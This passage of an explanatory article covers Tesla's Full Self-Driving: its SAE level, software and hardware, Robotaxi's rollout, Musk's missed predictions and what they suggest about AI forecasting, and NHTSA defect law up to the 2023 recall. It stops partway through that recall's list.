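# Tesla Full Self-Driving: autonomy promises, recalls and false-advertising cases

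## What Full Self-Driving is and what it can do

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance package that the American carmaker Tesla sells for its electric cars. It steers, brakes, accelerates, changes lanes, stops at traffic lights and follows a route to a destination, on city streets and highways. Tesla put it on sale in October 2016, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, presented it as software that would eventually drive with nobody watching. As of December 2026, the version in customers' cars, FSD (Supervised), still needs a driver to watch the road for the whole trip. Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, that carries passengers without a driver in parts of several US cities.

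People argue about how well FSD drives, whether Musk's forecasts came true, whether it has a safety defect, and whether Tesla advertised it honestly. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. How well it drives comes first because the other disputes depend on facts about its driving.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its J3016 standard, based on how the human and the system divide the work. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving and brings the car to a safe stop without help if something fails, so nobody has to watch. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) puts the FSD in customers' cars at Level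 2 and argues that only Levels 4 and 5 should be called "unsupervised", because a Level 3 car still has a driver who must be ready to take over.

A Level 4 system carries this responsibility only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and weather its maker intends it for. A taxi might drive itself only on dry days, below 45 miles an hour, inside one mapped part of a city. Level 5 has no such limits. Musk discussed such limits at Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026, when an investor asked why the taxi service did not cover a larger area. According to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNBC, he answered that Tesla must first confirm that the cars can safely handle especially dangerous intersections and complicated railway crossings.

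If a customer's Tesla drives the 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York and nobody touches the wheel or pedals, it is still a Level 2 car. The driver had to watch the road and was responsible for the whole trip, and Tesla never guaranteed that the car would handle the next junction on its own. A slow shuttle that pulls over and waits whenever it rains may be Level 4, although it is far less capable.

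The driver on the long trip never intervened, but supervision still matters because some trips go wrong and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. A trip without intervention is evidence about the system's reliability, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

### FSD, Autopilot and Robotaxi

Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, keeps the car in its lane and holds a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead. Unlike Autopilot, FSD can turn at junctions and follow a route through a city, but both systems are at the same SAE level. Robotaxi is a service for which Tesla chooses the roads, looks after the cars and employs the people who help when a car gets stuck.

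Robotaxi's performance is therefore poor evidence of how FSD will perform in a customer's car, which may be on any road in any weather. In *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Lambert (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the first step for customers as adding their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages. An owner's car would then drive unsupervised only where Robotaxi already operates.

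### How the software drives

FSD Beta, the city-street version that Tesla released to selected owners from October 2020, worked in three stages.

The perception stage took video from eight cameras around the car. Neural networks, which are programs trained on examples, turned the video into a model of the surroundings that included lane lines, curbs, traffic lights, and other vehicles and their speeds. At a public event in August 2021, Tesla's engineers explained how the networks merged the eight views into one overhead map, so that a truck spanning two cameras counted as one truck.

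The planning stage generated possible paths across the map, scored each one for collision risk, comfort and progress, and chose the best. Much of the scoring followed rules engineers wrote by hand. The control stage then turned that path into steering, acceleration and braking commands many times a second.

This layout made faults fairly easy to locate. If a car braked for a shadow, an engineer could check whether the map showed an object there. If it did, the fault was probably in perception rather than planning, and if it didn't, the fault was probably in planning.

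Until 2021, a forward-facing radar also fed data to the perception stage. In May of that year Tesla began delivering its Model 3 and Model Y in North America without radar, and it moved FSD to cameras alone. Tesla argued that people drive by sight, and that when two sensors disagree, the software must decide which to trust. Radar echoes from bridges and metal signs had caused needless braking. The argument for keeping radar is that it measures distance and closing speed directly and works through fog and glare, while a camera system must work out distance from images. Fog that hides a vehicle from one camera is also likely to hide it from the others. Most developers of driverless taxis have kept radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Federal regulators later investigated crashes in poor visibility.

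Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced most of the three-stage design for city streets with a single end-to-end neural network that takes in camera images and outputs driving commands. According to Tesla's release notes, the network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Highway driving stayed on the older software until late 2024.

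Tesla trains the network mainly by imitation. It gathers clips from its customers' cars, each with a record of what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. A training program feeds a clip to the network, compares the output with the driver's actions, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the difference. After millions of clips, the output resembles the driving that Tesla selected, including any bad habits it failed to filter out. A known weakness of imitation is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their clips contain few examples of recovering from it, and a small error can carry the car into a situation that the training data barely covers. Tesla's engineers have described using a learned simulator to generate such situations.

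Errors are harder to trace in the new design. An engineer who wants to know why a car ran a red light has no hand-written rule to look up, only a very large set of weights, none of which represents a red light. The usual fix is to add clips of the correct behavior and retrain the network, which can change how the car drives in other situations. Elluswamy gave Tesla's answer at a computer-vision conference in October 2025, saying that the same network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space or an explanation in words. These outputs are useful, but they do not prove that the information in them determined the steering.

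Version 13, from late 2024, added reversing, parking and starting from a parked position. Tesla built it for the fourth generation of its onboard computer. Until then, cars with that computer had gained little from it. Autoevolution reported in 2024 that they were still running third-generation software in emulation, although their hardware was three to eight times as powerful. Version 14 followed in October 2025 with a much larger neural network. The network now also handled detours around blocked roads, and the driver could choose where the car should stop on arrival, such as at the curb or in a driveway.

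In 2026 Tesla made v14 Lite, a reduced form of FSD version 14, for older cars. It also put version 14 into the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab runs the same FSD software as a Model Y taxi (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*), so the change of vehicle does not in itself improve the driving.

### The computers in the cars

Tesla said in October 2016 that its new cars had all the hardware they would need for full self-driving, but it has replaced the computer several times since. The 2016 cars had a computer built around Nvidia chips, and Tesla released a revised version, Hardware 2.5, in 2017. Hardware 3 (HW3), the first computer Tesla designed itself, arrived in 2019, and Hardware 4, now called AI4, followed in 2023. When HW3 came out, Musk promised a free upgrade to everyone who had bought FSD and said the sensors and wiring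 would not need to change, in a post that Teslarati reproduces.

On an earnings call in the spring of 2026, Musk said that HW3 could not run unsupervised FSD because it had only one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Musk said at the December meeting that Tesla had designed HW3 to have about a third of AI4's bandwidth, but that an outside supplier's component design in the chip's network controller had cut it to about an eighth. He likened this to a hardware bug. About 4 million cars, built between roughly 2019 and 2023, contain the computer. Wietlisbach (2026), in *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu*, calls this Musk's first admission of a hardware fault in HW3. Tesla had previously said that HW3 fell short because self-driving needed more computing power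 than expected. Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla found the problem.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory, and it limits the size of the network that a car can run. The published figures are 68 gigabytes a second for HW3 and 224 for AI4, close to the one-third ratio that Musk described. He says HW3 actually performs at an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, which would be 28 gigabytes a second, or about 40 percent of the published HW3 figure. If the computer had to read the whole network from memory for each video frame, 30 times a second, the network could occupy about 7.5 gigabytes on AI4, 2.3 on HW3 as designed, and 0.9 on HW3 as Musk says it performs. Real systems avoid some of this traffic by reusing data, but the proportions explain why owners of older cars get a "Lite" version.

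The fault does not fully explain why HW3 cars do not drive unsupervised. Without it, HW3 would still have had only a third of AI4's bandwidth, and customers' AI4 cars do not drive unsupervised either.

It is not yet settled what owners will get. Teslarati lists discounted trade-ins and a replacement computer among Tesla's offers, and WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that Musk has suggested people who bought FSD may get a discount on a new car. In October, Tesla skipped a question about HW3 upgrades that was among the five most popular with shareholders, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

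### Driverless service in December 2026

Robotaxi opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in the front seat of every car. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) recounts that Tesla then moved the employees to a car following each Robotaxi, and later to remote assistance. Driverless passenger rides began in Austin early in 2026, and by August the whole fleet there appeared to be driverless, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

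Musk told shareholders that when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla staff connect to it and drive it like a radio-controlled car. This is compatible with Level 4 if the car has already stopped safely by itself, but not if it depends on a remote operator to avoid a crash.

The service also runs in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and Tesla plans to add Las Vegas and Arizona. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car has a driver. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's California permit covered only rides in non-autonomous vehicles with a human driver. In October 2026, Lambert found that the cars still had drivers, which he attributed to Tesla's reluctance to give the state the data it requires from autonomous services.

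In every city, the cars stay within mapped zones. Lambert wrote in October that most of these zones covered small parts of their cities, and that the routes were mostly slow and largely avoided highways. Austin has since become an exception. Its zone grew by 56 percent to 689 square miles around the start of December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), although riders found they could not order a car everywhere inside it.

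Counts of the fleet differ wildly because they count different things:

- About two dozen, in August 2026, was Lambert's estimate of the driverless cars operating at any one moment across all cities.
- In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, gave 34 as the number of cars available for the enlarged Houston zone.
- More than 300 was Tesla's own figure that month for Cybercabs in operation in Austin.
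- More than 1,000 is the number of Cybercabs registered in Texas by early December, and a registered car need not be carrying passengers.
- More than 1,300 is the whole fleet, Model Ys included, on a crowd-sourced tracker that Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites.

Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026, 1 million in early September and nearly 2 million at its October earnings call. On December 2 it announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving or testing. There is some reason to think it did. The fleet was covering about 230,000 miles a day in early December, nearly three times its pace six weeks earlier, which implies about 80,000 a day in mid-October. The unsupervised totals for September and October imply only about 20,000 a day. A sudden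 acceleration in October could explain part of the gap, but October's total of nearly 2 million is still the latest that is clearly unsupervised. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company and the US leader in paid driverless rides, had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August.

Tesla is also starting to sell the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It opened orders in November to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* gives the price as $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month for the software, and reports that the car will work only inside mapped zones. Musk expected to sell "a few" in December. He said that Tesla had not yet finished the software owners would need to free a stuck car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),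 which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is asking how Tesla decided that the Cybercab is legal on public roads.

### What the miles can establish

For customers' cars, the most useful public number is the distance between critical interventions, when a driver takes over to prevent something dangerous. Tesla does not publish it in a form that outsiders can check. The FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteer owners log their drives, showed roughly one critical intervention every 500 miles for version 13 in early 2025. This rate is rough because the volunteers are not a random sample and some of their interventions were surely unnecessary. At that rate, an average American driver, who covers about 13,500 miles a year, would have to step in about 27 times a year if FSD drove all of them. A system ten times as good would still require two or three interventions a year, and a driver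 who has seen months of faultless driving may not be watching when one is needed.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three helps estimate event rates for the driverless fleet. If an event happens at an average rate of *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no events, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

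The 2,800-mile drive from Los Angeles to New York without an intervention is consistent with a rate as high as one intervention every 930 miles or so (3/2,800, the 95% upper bound), or about 14 a year for a car driven 13,000 miles. This doesn't account for unpublicized failed attempts, which would raise the estimate.

Two million miles without a crash would give an upper bound of 1.5 crashes per million miles. American drivers have about 6 million police-reported crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles. Because the typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, the average vehicle is in about 3.3 crashes per million miles. A clean record over 2 million miles would therefore be real evidence that the cars crash less often than average.

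Whether Tesla's robotaxi record is clean depends on what counts as a notable incident. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reports Tesla's July claim. Dow points to at least 17 incidents in government documents by May, though many of the cars still carried staff for much of that period, and some reportable incidents are too minor for anyone to call the police. In August a Model Y taxi drove through a row of bollards in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat. One crash in 2 million miles would raise the upper bound on the crash rate to 2.4 per million miles, and three would raise it to 3.9, which is worse than the national average.

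Two million miles is far too little driving to establish much about the death rate. With no deaths over that distance, the upper bound is 150 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for all US driving in 2024 was about 1.2, so the record could not rule out a system 100 times as deadly as the average driver. Lowering the bound to the national rate would take 250 million miles without a death, or about three years at the fleet's pace in early December. Even then, the comparison would favor the taxis, because slow city streets have fewer deaths per mile than the fast roads included in the national figure. The calculation also holds only if the software stays the same for all of those miles, and Tesla changes it several times a year.

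## Musk's predictions and what they show about forecasting AI

Musk was giving dates for self-driving Teslas before FSD went on sale. At the end of 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla had all the pieces and only had to refine them, and he predicted that cars would drive themselves in about two years, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation reprinted in Deccan Herald. Some people cite his record as a reason to distrust AI forecasts in general. Whether it justifies that distrust depends on what he predicted and why he was wrong.

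### Four kinds of statement in October 2016

On October 19, 2016, Tesla announced new cameras, new sensors and a new computer for its cars. Within about a day, it had made a claim about the present, released a demonstration, started selling a promised feature and issued a forecast.

Tesla's statement about its hardware was a claim about the present. In a 2016 blog post, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, the company said that every car in production would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a safety level well above a human driver's. On a press call the same day, Musk specified Level 5, the top SAE grade. The claim was already either true or false, but nobody could check it in 2016 because it depended on how much computing power the finished software would need, and Tesla had not written that software. The claim was therefore partly a forecast.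 Two people who worked on the project told the Times that the statement surprised the engineers, some of whom thought it impossible to fulfill. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2024, Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of people who had bought FSD, and that this would be "painful and difficult".

Tesla warned in the same blog post that the new cars would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking and lane holding, which cars with the earlier hardware already had.

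Tesla sold FSD as a promise of future features. In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and another $3,000 for FSD, according to *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The Drive noted that the $3,000 bought no extra features at the time of purchase. Tesla had nevertheless already barred owners from using a self-driving Tesla to carry passengers for Uber, Fortune (2016) reported, allowing them to do so only on its own planned network. Tesla's sales material gave no delivery date and made the upgrade depend on testing and regulatory approval. On its *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* page, Tesla similarly says that the system must first show reliability "far in excess of human drivers" over billions of miles.

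Musk gave a date separately, telling reporters that he felt "pretty good" about a drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch", charging included. He was forecasting one trip, which is a much easier target than a product that works for every owner. LoSavio says he took the forecast to mean that he would have the software within a year or two.

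### The "Paint It Black" video

In the demonstration, a film of about four minutes, a Tesla Model X drives from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, stops at red lights and parks itself. An opening caption says that the person in the driver's seat is "only there for legal reasons" and is doing nothing, and that "the car is driving itself". According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023), Musk dictated the caption and had emailed the Autopilot team after two in the morning to stress the importance of the drive. When Tesla released the film, he wrote on Twitter that the car drove with "no human input at all".

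*Watch What Tesla's Fully Autonomous Future Looks Like* (Korosec, 2016) presented Tesla's video as an illustration of where the company was headed, but the video's caption and Musk's tweet about it were in the present tense.

The fullest account of the filming comes from Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI. He testified in the summer of 2022 in a lawsuit against Tesla by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier with Autopilot engaged. The family's lawyer asked him about the video. Elluswamy was an engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016 and sat in the back seat during filming, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

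KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, describes testimony by Tesla's director of software about the company's 2016 Autopilot demo video. He said that the team had chosen the route beforehand and mapped it in three dimensions, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers took over during test runs, and the team needed several takes to get one without an intervention. A test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking with nobody inside. Asked whether the video showed how a production car performed at the time, he answered, "It does not." He said its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". TechSpot's *Tesla's director of software admits 2016 Autopilot demo video was staged* quotes him as saying that the Autopilot customers had in 2016 could not respond to traffic lights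 at all.

Musk's emails show that he knew the film differed from the product. He told the team it was "fine to hardcode some of it" because Tesla would replace the shortcuts with production software later. He also said he would present the drive as something a Tesla *will* be able to do.

Electrek's *Here's the real story behind Tesla's 'staged' self-driving video* (2023) defends the film, arguing that the footage is unedited, that the car drove the route on custom software, and that anyone could have known about the repeated runs since 2017, when Tesla filed its test data with California. But *Tesla staged Autopilot demo video, says director of software* reports that Elluswamy could not recall whether the person in the driver's seat had used the accelerator or the brake, so his testimony leaves open whether the car did all of the driving even in the take that Tesla used.

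The test data also show that one clean take proves little. Tesla's cars covered 550 miles in autonomous mode on California roads in 2016, 530 of them in October, around the time of filming. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, calculates that a driver took over about every 2.94 miles. If takeovers came at random at that rate, about 13 percent of six-mile runs would have none, so a crew willing to keep filming would soon get a clean take.

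Huang's lawyer called showing the film without a disclaimer "obviously misleading". Fortune (2023) argued that the film also mattered to investors because it supported Tesla's standing on the stock market as a technology company rather than a carmaker.

### The dated predictions

The table gives eight predictions with the occasion on which Tesla made each one. All are Musk's except the last, which is Elluswamy's.

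| Occasion | Words used | Kind of target | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press call, October 19, 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | Demonstration | End of 2017 | Tesla never staged it; owners reported supervised coast-to-coast drives around the start of 2026 | About 8 years, for the supervised version |
| ARK Invest podcast, February 2019 | "Feature complete" | Supervised features | End of 2019 | Selected owners got city-street driving in October 2020; starting from a parked position and parking came in late 2024 | 10 months to 5 years |
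| Tesla's Autonomy Day, April 22, 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | Fleet size | End of 2020 | About 1,300 cars | Almost 6 years so far |
| Earnings call, January 2021 | "Reliability in excess of a human this year" | Unsupervised use | End of 2021 | Customers must still supervise | Almost 5 years so far |
| Earnings call, January 29, 2025 | Cars in Austin "with no one in them" | Unsupervised use | June 2025 | Service opened on time with an employee in each car; the first rides without one came in January 2026 | About 7 months |
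| Earnings call, April 22, 2025 | Owners could sleep and "wake up at your destination" in many cities | Unsupervised use | End of 2025 | Not available | Almost 1 year so far |
| Earnings call, July 23, 2025 | Ride-hailing for "half the population of the US" | Coverage | End of 2025 | Driverless service in parts of six metropolitan areas | Almost 1 year so far |
| Earnings call, October 21, 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, inside Robotaxi zones | Unsupervised use | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |

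Tesla has delivered most of what it promised for cars supervised by a human, though years late, and has delivered driverless rides on a small scale. Its targets for scale are the furthest from being met. InsideHook's *A New York Times Exposé Pulls Back the Curtain* counts the million robotaxis among Musk's failed promises, and a million is more than 700 times the present fleet. Robotaxi was also supposed to reach half the population. About 31 million people live in the six metropolitan areas with driverless service, so it would reach 9 percent of Americans even if it covered every street in those areas.

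Musk's prediction of a coast-to-coast drive is the hardest to score. On December 31, 2025, an owner named David Moss reported that his Model 3 had driven 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in under three days without an intervention, even for parking. In January 2026, a team led by Alex Roy, a writer known for cross-country driving records, reported doing the same from Los Angeles to New York. These reports rest mostly on the drivers' own accounts and the data they shared, but each makes the other more believable. People still plugged in the chargers and watched the road. Other attempts failed, including one in 2025 by two Tesla enthusiasts who hit debris within about 60 miles of setting out from San Diego.

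In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98 percent of the way while they worked the pedals, but no such car went on sale for decades.

If the owners' drives count as meeting the 2016 forecast, meeting it took 7.7 times as long as Musk predicted. He allowed 438 days, from October 19, 2016, to the end of 2017, and Moss finished after 3,360 days. For the driverless rides in Austin, Musk allowed five months and Tesla needed almost twelve, about 2.4 times as long.

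Applying these ratios to the current target gives very different dates. Elluswamy's date was about eight months away when he gave it. Multiplying that wait by 2.4 moves the date to the middle of 2028, and multiplying it by 7.7 moves it to early 2032. Neither date is much of a forecast, since the next delay may not resemble an earlier one. In April 2025 Musk was also promising owners unsupervised driving in about eight months. A year and a half later the wait was still about eight months, and Tesla had narrowed the offer from a car that takes its sleeping owner anywhere to one confined to Robotaxi zones, as Lambert points out.

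In July 2023 Musk admitted that his predictions had been early, calling himself "the boy who cried FSD", and then predicted that FSD would drive better than humans by the end of that year.

### Whether Musk is a typical forecaster

Some people conclude from this record that everyone should push back their dates for advanced AI. They argue that Tesla was wrong by years despite having money, engineers and more driving data than almost anyone, so other confident forecasts are probably too early as well. This argument assumes that Musk's dates resemble other AI forecasts, that technical difficulty caused the delay, and that other uses of AI need to be as reliable as driving.

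Unlike most forecasters, Musk was selling the product he was forecasting, at prices that had risen to $10,000 by 2021. This gave him a reason to name early dates, because a buyer who expects a car to drive itself next year will pay more than one who expects to wait ten years. Amnon Shashua, who runs Tesla's former supplier Mobileye, told the Times that people should not get "hung up on what Tesla says", because its goal is to build a business. On that view, Musk's dates are closer to advertising than to forecasting and are weak evidence about forecasters who have nothing to sell.

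Musk's pay now also depends partly on FSD. *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026 and that these count toward Musk's 2025 pay award. One of the award's goals is 10 million subscriptions. Another is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, a number Musk once promised for 2020 and which Tesla's board gave him ten years to reach. The award gives him a continuing interest in persuading people to subscribe, though it cannot explain what he said in 2016 or 2019.

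Incentives do not fully explain Musk's errors, because people without a car to sell were wrong about self-driving too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds in 2016 that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, and lost. Ford said in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel for taxi fleets by 2021, but later closed the venture developing the technology. Optimism was widespread in the field, although the Times found Google, Toyota and Nissan much more cautious in public than Musk.

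Unlike Musk's predictions, forecasts about other kinds of AI have often underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in AI gave it 8.6 percent, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The evaluation group METR estimated in early 2025 that the best model had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached a little over three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for the best model that month was more than ten hours, with a wide margin of error.

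A rule that multiplied every AI forecast by Musk's ratio would have made these predictions worse.

### What caused the delay

Musk explained the delay in July 2021 by writing that self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he had not expected it to be so hard. At other times Tesla has cited regulation. That explains little of the delay in California, Tesla's home state when it began selling FSD, because the federal court noted evidence in 2025 that Tesla had never applied there for approval of a system at Level 3 or above.

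Waymo's record suggests that Tesla's choices also delayed it. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla's first such rides, so limited driverless service was possible with the technology of that time. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and rely on detailed maps of a limited area. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads and found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury.

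Some Tesla engineers had argued for more sensors, but Musk insisted on cameras alone. In 2015 Hal Ockerse, a manager, proposed extra hardware that could take over if part of Autopilot failed, and Musk rejected the idea because it would slow the project, according to two people who knew about the meeting. Eight former Autopilot engineers told the Times that Musk's comparison of cameras to human eyes was deeply flawed, although some said colleagues had agreed with him.

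Sensors are only part of the difference between the companies. Waymo restricted where its cars could go, while Tesla was trying to build a system that worked on any road. Tesla removed the human from its taxis only after confining them to mapped zones, and those taxis used neither lidar nor radar. This is evidence against the claim that cameras can never be enough, and it suggests that trying to drive everywhere caused much of Tesla's delay.

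But Waymo was late too. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, where Waymo began, said in September 2012 that the public would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. The Phoenix service opened to everyone after eight years, 1.6 times as long as he had predicted. That ratio may be a fairer measure of how much the technology itself surprised people, although it comes from a single company that still served only a few cities several years later.

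### How reliable other AI has to be

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision from 2017 to 2022, drew on that experience in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes about the same amount of work. He expected useful AI agents to take about a decade to mature, because mistakes in important software, like mistakes in driving, can do serious harm.

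FSD's figures fit this description at first. Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Tesla's test cars needed human intervention about every three miles in 2016, and volunteers' logs put the figure for customers' cars at roughly 500 miles in early 2025, an improvement of a little over two nines in eight years. Reaching one failure every 300,000 miles, about how often an average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash, would take almost three more nines, or another ten years at the same pace. The comparison is rough, since many interventions would not have ended in a crash. Tesla nonetheless had cars carrying passengers with no one else on board within a year, so either the software improved faster than before, or the mapped zones were much easier than the roads its customers use, or both.

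On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every New Year since. He argues that people see a demonstration and assume the product is close, when most of the time goes into handling rare cases, reducing costs and adapting streets and institutions. He applies the same argument to humanoid robots and language models.

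Patel argued the opposite to Karpathy. He said that mistakes in most office work don't kill anyone, so a company can start using an AI that is much less reliable than a self-driving car has to be. Developers of self-driving cars also spent years building perception and common sense that today's language models already bring to new tasks. And a taxi company has to buy another car for each additional ride it offers at the same time, whereas a software company can copy an agent for very little. A 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, offers some support for taking short timelines seriously. No product depended on the forecast, which described AI year by year up to 2026 and anticipated the spread of chatbots and American limits on chip exports to China.

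Patel and Karpathy are partly talking about different tasks, which differ in whether someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. Suppose an AI solves a certain kind of mathematics problem on one attempt in ten, and a computer can check each answer with little computation. Fifty independent attempts will then produce at least one correct solution 99.5 percent of the time, and the failures waste only computing time. A car gets only one attempt at each junction. If it handled 99.9 percent of junctions correctly, it would still have a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a thousand junctions.

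METR found that even in software, requiring a model to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half cut the length of task it could handle to about a fifth. Tesla's delays are a reasonable guide to how soon AI will move money or run machinery with nobody checking its work, but a poor guide to how soon it will write programs that pass their tests or find proofs that a computer can verify.

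## Safety defects: the 2023 recall and the federal investigations

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. Tesla issued a recall for FSD Beta in February 2023 at NHTSA's request. NHTSA has since opened two investigations into possible defects in the FSD that customers use. As of early December 2026, it had not announced that either investigation had closed or led to a recall.

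### What counts as a defect

The Act covers defects in a vehicle's performance as well as its parts, so software defects qualify. In 1975 a federal appeals court set out the working test in a case about broken wheels on General Motors trucks. A vehicle has a defect if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including failures from misuse the maker could have foreseen. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk to safety. There is no fixed threshold for the number of failures, because a fault that locks the steering is more dangerous than one that dims a light.

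In early December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas that could allegedly accelerate by themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026). *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no evidence that the alleged electronics flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed.

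Driver error does not rule out a defect. If FSD runs a red light while the driver is watching a phone, the driver has made a mistake, but FSD could still be defective if its design makes that inattention predictable or if it acts too suddenly for even an attentive driver to stop it.

Whether FSD has a defect is also a separate question from its overall safety record. An airbag that saves hundreds of lives is still defective if some of its inflators spray metal fragments, and a sports car with no defect may have a terrible record because it attracts reckless drivers. FSD could therefore be safer than the average driver and still need a recall.

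### From crash report to recall

NHTSA learns of possible defects from owners' complaints, news reports and manufacturers. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time during the 30 seconds before impact.

Stephen Field, who was 82, died in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on July 6, 2025, when a Model 3 went through a stop sign and collided with the car he was driving. Local news stories did not mention driver assistance, but Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a crash report in which Tesla had marked its system "Verified Engaged", meaning that the car's own data confirmed it was on. The public record does not establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, because Tesla redacts report details as confidential business information.

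If a pattern emerges, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the manufacturer for data and decides whether to investigate further. The next stage is an engineering analysis, in which NHTSA studies the problem in more technical detail and sometimes compares the cars with those of other manufacturers. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It usually finishes the analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. A manufacturer can agree to a recall at any point. If it refuses, NHTSA can order one, but the manufacturer may fight the order in court, where the government has to prove the defect.

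A safety defect legally requires a recall even if the company can repair it over the internet, as Tesla can with its software, instead of in a garage. Musk has called the word "recall" anachronistic for such a fix. In 2021 Tesla updated Autopilot to better recognize emergency vehicles but did not file a recall, and NHTSA demanded to know why (Carrier Management, 2021). Unlike an ordinary update, a recall includes a public description of the defect, a letter to every owner and federal oversight of the repair.

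### The February 2023 recall

The recall numbered 23V-085 covered 362,758 cars, every Tesla in the US that had FSD Beta or was about to receive it. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company estimated that all of them had the defect. It described four situations in which the software might break traffic laws "or customs" before some drivers stepped in:

- driving through certain intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for a while
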